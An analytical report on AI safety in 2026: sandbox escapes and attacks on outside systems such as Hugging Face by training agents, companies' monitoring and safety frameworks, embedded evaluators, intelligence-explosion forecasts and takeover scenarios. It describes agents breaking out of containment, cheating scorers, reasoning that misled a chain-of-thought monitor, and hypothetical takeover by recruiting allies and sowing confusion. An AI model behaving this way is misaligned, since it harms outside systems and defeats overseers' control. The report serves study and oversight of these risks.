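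Careless configuration therefore seems to explain much of how the agents reached real systems and why nobody stopped them sooner, but it explains much less well why some continued once they had good evidence that they were doing something wrong. Better isolation would protect outsiders during a test, but not when a customer gives the same model internet access for legitimate work.

The two readings also overlap, because people build the tasks a model learns from. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During a month-long freeze in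 April, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its regular training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

OpenAI's records fit this explanation. Training reinforced attempts to find hidden files or probe the system, and these attempts became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The explanation fits Mythos 5's biased reasoning less well. Anthropic found examples of this reasoning in training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

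### What the companies changed

OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more thoroughly and restricted their internet access. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

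Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations, then restarted them with a program that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. It asked outside testers to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. It also asked them to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but a model that was told it had no access may think that everything it finds is simulated.

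When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Separate monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer models also misbehave less. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, in every case the newer models first said, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is hard to apply to real systems.

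AISI is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test. It is also checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

OpenAI's September incident came less than four weeks after the company described its new controls, which evidently did not block every route to the internet. The company did disclose the problem sooner than it had in July, and it paused some training.

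METR wants the worst incidents to be investigated or reviewed by independent researchers who can run the models involved and analyse their training data. Its agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this than its agreement with OpenAI did. The Anthropic agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information with the investigators.

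## Company safety commitments and how far they bind

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how to respond to the summer's incidents, and they also wrote most of the safety rules they follow. The company that writes a safety framework usually also judges whether a model has become dangerous and whether its response is good enough.

### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company tests each new model against the threshold. If the model reaches it, or the company can't rule out that it does, the framework requires safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Someone at the company then decides whether the safeguards are adequate and whether to release the model, hold it back or stop training it.

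These are often called if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to a minimum viable product, an early version that a company improves as it finds faults. He thought research into AI risk could easily take decades to mature, so companies should adopt rough commitments and keep revising them. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle open questions.

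It is sensible for a company to revise its safety commitments, since nobody yet knows how to write them well. But the company can also use revisions to weaken them, and it is most likely to want to when keeping them becomes expensive.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical"

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for hacking ability. A model is "High" if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, because such a model could do serious damage from inside the company.

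OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Acting on that possibility makes sense because tests increasingly fail to show the upper limit of what the most capable models can do.

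On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen some restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

The Critical finding therefore changed who could use which abilities and delayed some work, but it did not stop the release. Crossing a threshold does not inherently have to stop a release. But the restrictions have to work, because the model still has the ability, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it tested Astra with OpenAI's filters off.

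The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. OpenAI's August pause covered only the work that fell short of its new controls. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether those controls met the Critical standard, which was also for OpenAI to judge.

### Anthropic's two levels for biological and chemical weapons

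Frameworks cover deliberate misuse by people as well as hacking by misaligned agents. Anthropic's has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

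In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both statements can be true, because a model might help experts a great deal with known weapons without helping them invent worse ones.

Still, the judgement is hard to check. Nobody can responsibly have a team build a novel weapon to test whether a model helps. Evaluators have to rely on partial tasks and expert opinion, and reasonable people could disagree about how much partial help is enough to cross the threshold.

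### Where the frameworks give way

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

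Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its influence. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's concern about rivals is reasonable, but its exception covers most of the situations in which a pause would be difficult. A company with a long lead can pause for a while and stay ahead. The leading American laboratories are so closely matched that Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant.

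OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. When the company announced the 2025 version, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has really changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

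The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may only slow one. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose filters stop 60%. OpenAI could then lower its rate to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would be assessing that risk while losing customers to the rival. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this exception may change.

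### What outside graders think

Two nonprofits grade the companies' safety work. In July 2025 one of them, the Future of Life Institute, gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. By December 2025 OpenAI's overall grade had risen to a C+ and Google DeepMind's to a C.

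SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35% in 2025, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The two graders agreed on the top two companies but not on Meta and Google DeepMind, so small differences in rank probably reflect the grading method as much as the company.

All of these grades predate the incidents of 2026 and Anthropic's February revision, though the institute criticised the revision in its Summer 2026 index. A grade also reflects what a company has published more than what its engineers do each day, and the incidents mostly concerned the engineers' daily work.

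### Pauses of training and testing

Both companies held back work in 2026 at some cost to themselves.

| Company | When | What it stopped | Whether it has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Yes, after two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Yes, on 28 August |
| OpenAI | September | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Probably, at least in part |
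| Anthropic | Summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations | Yes, with new safeguards |
| Anthropic | Summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Yes, after several weeks |
| Anthropic | November | Pre-training of its next model | No; due to start in January 2027 |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. After an agent reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it gave no date. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. GPT-6.2 Astra has since appeared, which suggests that at least some of the work restarted.

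Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong, but Amodei said no incident or specific concern prompted Anthropic's delay in pre-training, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January, although smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

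WPXI reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Anthropic loses less progress if the smaller-scale research is productive.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. Something else may have caused the rise, since Amodei's essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reported that shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell.

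Anthropic therefore did more in November than its February policy clearly required. This is an encouraging sign about the people now in charge, but it offers less assurance about future decisions, because Anthropic can choose differently next time without breaking a promise.

### Embedded evaluators: the promise and the access

Outsiders can't tell whether a company keeps its commitments if they depend on the company for the evidence. Embedded evaluators are supposed to fix this. In September Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team that would verify whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Altman promised to match this commitment. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

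When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company shared unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and allowed interviews with key employees. But someone working inside the company might find problems that nobody thought to mention to a reviewer, who has to know which documents to ask for.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted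 material.

These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. NDTV carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about revealing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The architecture could matter for safety, as the alarm over Astra's reported use of looped Transformers suggests. An evaluator who doesn't know a model's design might struggle to judge how much its written reasoning leaves out.

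OpenAI took longer to announce its programme and divided the work among four organisations. It named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Overall risk, with access like that of internal risk teams | No access to model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
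| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them | Four months; approved employees only |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

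Apollo Research's work shows what this access can add to ordinary testing before release. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first question, Apollo will get training records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo had only three days to test Astra before its release.

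OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property or because providing it is not technically feasible, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another condition, under which Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

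That right to explain is valuable because readers can at least see that something is missing, but it doesn't help much if an employee never speaks up. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. That might well deter an employee who wants to report a problem with their manager's project.

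Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for two outside teams that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak has a grievance, because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, but he also knows unusually well what outside investigators need.

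OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord but clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. He still welcomes it and considers the four evaluators credible, although Goodfire's part looks to him more like contract work than independent assessment.

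By December Anthropic had come much closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI had, but the small size of its arrangement is an obvious limit. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quoted Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience behind them. John Strand, who owns another security company, was much more enthusiastic and hoped other developers would do the same.

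The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back. Bank supervisors have more power because their regulator can compel a bank to let them in and to act on what they find. METR can tell the public if Anthropic ignores a danger, but it can't make the company stop.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

In his November essay, Amodei proposed making some of these checks legally binding. Mynavi News and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describe what a law based on his five principles would require. Anthropic has taken voluntary steps in the same direction.

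| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training and internal use as well as release; publication of serious incidents | Regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders; power to block release, training or internal use | Reviews by METR and SecureBio |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | METR's team of six |
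| Limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next one | A trial of a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Power to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security | A delay of at least six weeks in pre-training |

The proposals go further than those Amodei published in June, which focused on public reports, independent evaluation and the power to block a release. The new ones would also let regulators stop a company from training a model or using it internally. This matters because the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

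The fifth principle would write the basic idea of a safety framework into law by requiring a model that reached a threshold to have the matching safeguards before work could continue. Anthropic had dropped much the same promise in February because it did not want to stop alone. Its support for a rule that would also stop its rivals, at least the American ones, is consistent with that reason. But if Congress passes no such law, Anthropic is left with the weaker promise.

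The waiting period is the most novel of the five. Suppose a company finishes a much better model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. The newest model could help for 106 of those days with a 14-day wait, but for only 30 with a 90-day wait. Staff could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company would lose only the extra help the new one would have provided. In return, people would have time to study the new model before it affects its successor.

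A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counts as a large increase in capability. A regulator could measure the total improvement since the last wait, but it would need a reliable way to measure capability. Under Amodei's proposal, the regulator could also extend a waiting period. Anthropic's 14-day trial allows work on security and safety during the wait, once the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

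Some of Anthropic's other measures are ordinary security work. It has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. It has begun requiring highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Mathur reported. It also now assesses whether a major change to its algorithms would make a model harder to monitor before using the change in training. This addresses the worry about new architectures, though Anthropic will make the assessment itself.

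Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, supports the principles but doubts that the first two would force a reluctant company to change. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a developer such as xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company may reasonably keep its legal obligations narrower than its ambitions, but it can then abandon the ambitions without breaking the law.

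Under Amodei's proposal, a developer that obeyed every AI regulation would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The proposal would also let states set stricter safety rules than the federal government in most areas.

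## From present shortfalls to a risk for the whole world

Amodei admits that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. It takes a longer argument to get from there to a danger for the whole world. No laboratory leader sets that argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. AI models already act against their instructions.
2. Developers' checks do not reliably catch or stop this.
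3. The models' capabilities are rising fast.
4. A much more capable system with the same faults could do damage on a global scale.
5. Nothing forces developers to wait until they have fixed the faults.

If all five are true, a developer could build a system capable of global damage before anyone knows how to control it.

There is good evidence that models act against their instructions and that checks miss it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, and Anthropic did not notice for months. But most of this evidence comes from hacking tests, and outsiders know much less about ordinary work inside the companies. According to Gioino, Chan told reporters that the evaluations laboratories publish "maybe have not been representative" of how the models are used. The checks do catch some faults. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding one in its own tests.

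It is also largely true that nothing forces developers to wait, at least in the United States. Testing before release is voluntary there, and OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume. A new law could change this.

AI capabilities have measurably risen, but the argument also depends on a forecast that they will keep rising. The claim about global damage is entirely a forecast, because no AI system has caused damage on that scale. People who accept the other premises still disagree about whether one soon could.

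### Amodei's botnet forecast

Amodei worries that by sometime between March and September 2027, a more capable but equally misaligned version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet using a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the potential damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. He gives no probability that the agents would do this.

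The length of the tasks that models can complete is a rough guide to how much could change in that time. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months. METR's data suggest a doubling time of about three months since 2024 and about seven months before that.

| Doubling time | Task length after 6 months | Task length after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 times as long | 16 times as long |
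| 4 months | 2.8 times as long | 8 times as long |
| 7 months | 1.8 times as long | 3.3 times as long |

If the best model can do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, an eightfold increase would bring that to 128 hours, or about three working weeks. No hacker could take over the internet in three weeks, so the forecast must depend on more than an increase in task length.

The global risk scenario requires many agents to work together for a long time. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that they could, since about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files for five days. Their skills would also have to carry over from practice programs to live systems, where a clumsy attempt may alert the defenders. METR's time horizons don't measure whether the skills would carry over.

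The agents would also need somewhere to run. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers, so it could stop them once it knew what they were doing. A persistent swarm would have to stay hidden from its developer or run a copy of the model elsewhere, and most hijacked computers lack the specialised chips that frontier models need. This may be the weakest part of the forecast. But OpenAI's agents did gain full control of one of the company's research clusters, and such clusters usually have those chips.

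Defenders would also have to fall behind. They can use AI to find and fix flaws, but Rai points out that many hospitals and public institutions rely on outdated software, and they may be slow to install patches. Finally, the agents would need a reason to seize computers. The Hugging Face agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer. Others might seize computers for a similarly minor reason, such as getting more processing power for a task, but that is a further assumption.

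All of these assumptions could be true, and an attacker with thousands of agents gets many attempts. Still, the trend in task length alone doesn't imply an interval of 6 to 12 months. Amodei bases the interval on the accelerating rate of AI development, so it depends heavily on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

In 1964 the early computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", because it could design even better machines. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the AI tools that researchers use today. Some observers see them as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see a more mundane advance, like the replacement of machine code by modern programming languages.

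*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a long case for taking the first view seriously. The group that published it on 28 September 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people from rival laboratories, among them Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a laboratory can use a better model almost immediately, whereas better chips take years.

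The mechanism is a loop in which AI systems that can do research add to a laboratory's workforce and build better systems, which add even more to it. Chan and colleagues estimate that this workforce could reach the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a possible error of about ten times in either direction. They start with the 10 trillion or so tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI can generate each day. They divide this by 500,000, the average number of tokens models produced in one benchmark of AI research on tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes a model, not yet built, that matches human experts and costs no more to run than today's models.

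Several things could slow the loop down. Discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Experiments use a lot of computing power, and useful training data may run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of how many researchers are available.

Chan and colleagues use a simple model for the first of these problems. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, λ the extent to which extra research labour speeds up discovery, and β the extent to which discovery gets harder as *A* rises. Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labour grows in proportion to *A*, so

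growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is a constant. If λ is greater than β, progress keeps speeding up. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

Chan and colleagues take λ to be 1.40 and β to be 1.01, based on earlier work on three fields of AI. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

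If the difference between λ and β were 0.1 instead of 0.39, the same formula would give about five years instead of a year and a half. The difference might be negative, because in two of the three fields the 90% interval for the ratio of λ to β includes values below 1. The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and data, and the year and a half starts only when AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the evidence preliminary.

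They conclude that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but is probably approaching it. They also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, though these depend heavily on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, task length would reach about ten working months by June 2028 if it doubled every four months, but only about six weeks if it doubled every seven.

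An intelligence explosion would worsen most of the shortfalls that laboratory leaders describe. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that automating AI research may speed up capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's ability to respond. People would also do less of the research, so they would have fewer chances to notice a fault, and a misaligned model could pass its faults on to its successor. AI could speed up safety research as well, but nobody knows whether the speedup would be enough.

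### Whether AI is already speeding itself up

Amodei goes further than the paper, because he thinks AI has already been speeding up its own development since about the summer.

Anthropic's own figures show that AI does much more of the work than before. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

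But AI's share of the work does not directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If a laboratory's staff do 100 units of work a month and AI then adds enough to account for 26% of the new total, output rises to about 135 units, an increase of roughly a third. The real gain might be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller, if AI does the less important work or the laboratory lacks the chips to run more experiments.

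A 26% share is therefore consistent with Anthropic's finding in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The writer Ramez Naam was also sceptical of an acceleration, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This supports Amodei's claim that AI is advancing faster more strongly than it supports his explanation, because extra chips, money and staff also speed up progress.

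Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a more direct test. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A better model makes research more productive, which in turn makes algorithms more efficient. Historically, research productivity and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, and a 15% gain in efficiency is worth roughly one more point on the index. So if each point makes research at least 15% more productive, every improvement leads to another at least as large.

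The current productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. A 15% gain per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

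An average over 16 points can hide a recent change, however. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had made engineers four times as productive, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. If engineers had become only twice as productive, the gain would be 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They need data that only the companies have, such as their spending on running AI models for research.

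They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with quick, clear results, such as programming and mathematics, but more slowly at messier work. This would help the hackers Amodei describes more than it would help an AI that had to manage a factory or win over a population.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano raised his estimate of the chance that the acceleration would last from 50% in September to about two-thirds by 10 November, though he considered the data weak. He said AI could acceptably do about 40% of a set of roughly ten-hour freelance jobs, up from less than 2% a year earlier. He also cited October's advances in mathematics, and said that three METR researchers had reached a similar conclusion from Anthropic's private data but could not publish it.

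The freelance results are impressive, but they come from a benchmark. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice, or whether this automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

Progress is clearly fast and AI contributes to it, but nobody has shown that the loop can sustain itself. The wider argument doesn't strictly require that, because models would still become far more capable if task length kept doubling every four months, though later than in an explosion. The extra time would matter a great deal to anyone trying to fix the models' faults.

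### Christiano's account of a takeover

Christiano gave the most detailed account of the worst outcome in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, but Christiano and Wiblin say he spoke only for himself. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback.

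Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people might die, but he would count it as a takeover even if nobody did.

His explanation of why AI might attempt this starts with training, where developers reward high scores and models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

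It is fairly easy to see how training could lead a model to resist human control, because a person who can correct it or switch it off may prevent it from getting a high score. An ambition to control everything is harder to explain this way, since most tasks don't require it. But a model that expected people to interfere with all its future tasks might have a reason to remove their power to do so.

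In the second lecture Christiano described how a takeover might succeed, through hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. He argued that an AI system would not have to fight everyone at once. It could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals", as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government tried to shut it down, it could spread confusion, so that an ordinary person couldn't tell whether to blame AI, the government or a technology company.

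News reports tend to merge Christiano's probabilities, but he was talking about several different events and attached different conditions to them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | His estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% | A personal judgement |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% | A personal judgement |
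| 9 November | AI takeover | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI in the fastest, easiest way |
| 9 November | AI takeover within three years | "High risk" | None stated; he expects the fastest path to be avoided |
| 16 November | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within one year | 1 in 3 | Development continues on its present course without slowing |

The last estimate comes from Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an introduction to a podcast interview. It is about whether such an AI will exist, not whether it will try to overthrow anyone, so it can't be compared directly with the 4% from September. The coin flip applies to a path Christiano does not expect developers to take. He thinks the risk remains "exceptionally high" with realistic policies, but he gave no number for that case and said any number would be subjective.

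He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so this implies that AI has at least about a 20% chance of killing a typical person in the room at some point. This could be consistent with his September estimates, because it covers a lifetime instead of three years, but it is a very strong claim to make without a model.

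Other researchers also give high estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and Hinton said that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus sees serious risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but no credible near-term route to extinction. There are no past AI takeovers on which to base a probability, so agreement between experts may reflect shared assumptions more than independent evidence.

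Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, considers the escapes and break-ins seriously worrying but doubts that rogue AI will use military force to overthrow governments. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. She suggests that a company could gradually hand more work to its agents until a rogue swarm controls both the company and the development of its future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models completely.

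Steckler thinks that seizing "hard power" is much more difficult than such accounts suggest. He wants safety advocates to focus on poorly controlled AI in military systems, which could do great harm without a takeover, and he argues that many of the same remedies would reduce both risks. The disagreement is partly about how much control people will hand over to AI. Cotra's route requires governments to make themselves dependent on AI, while Amodei's botnet doesn't need their cooperation. Governments would have years to decide against that dependence, or much less time if there were an intelligence explosion.

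Christiano wants developers to slow down now. Patel reports that Christiano wants them to pause work on improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes him as saying that slowing down during an explosion in AI capabilities would be "very costly and painful", partly because a system a laboratory held back might leak or be stolen. If he is right, poor security is a reason to slow down early, since it could make a later pause much less useful.

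### Misuse and concentrated power

The other global dangers that laboratory leaders name, misuse and concentrated power, depend partly on different shortfalls.

| Danger | Who or what does the harm | Shortfalls that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A misaligned AI system | Unreliable alignment; tests that models recognise; weaker monitoring; poor containment |
| Cyberattacks and biological weapons | People who misuse a model | Filters that users can bypass; uncertain danger thresholds; theft or publication of the weights |
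| Concentrated power | A company, a government or a small group within one | Secrecy about internal models; limited outside access; promises that a company can rewrite |

A model that always did exactly what its user wanted would be much less likely to escape human control, but it would be a better tool for a terrorist. Preventing misuse requires the model to refuse some users or the developer to deny them access. Evaluation awareness matters less for misuse, because a terrorist wants the model to cooperate. However, a model that hides its abilities during testing could still mislead the people who decide which safeguards it needs.

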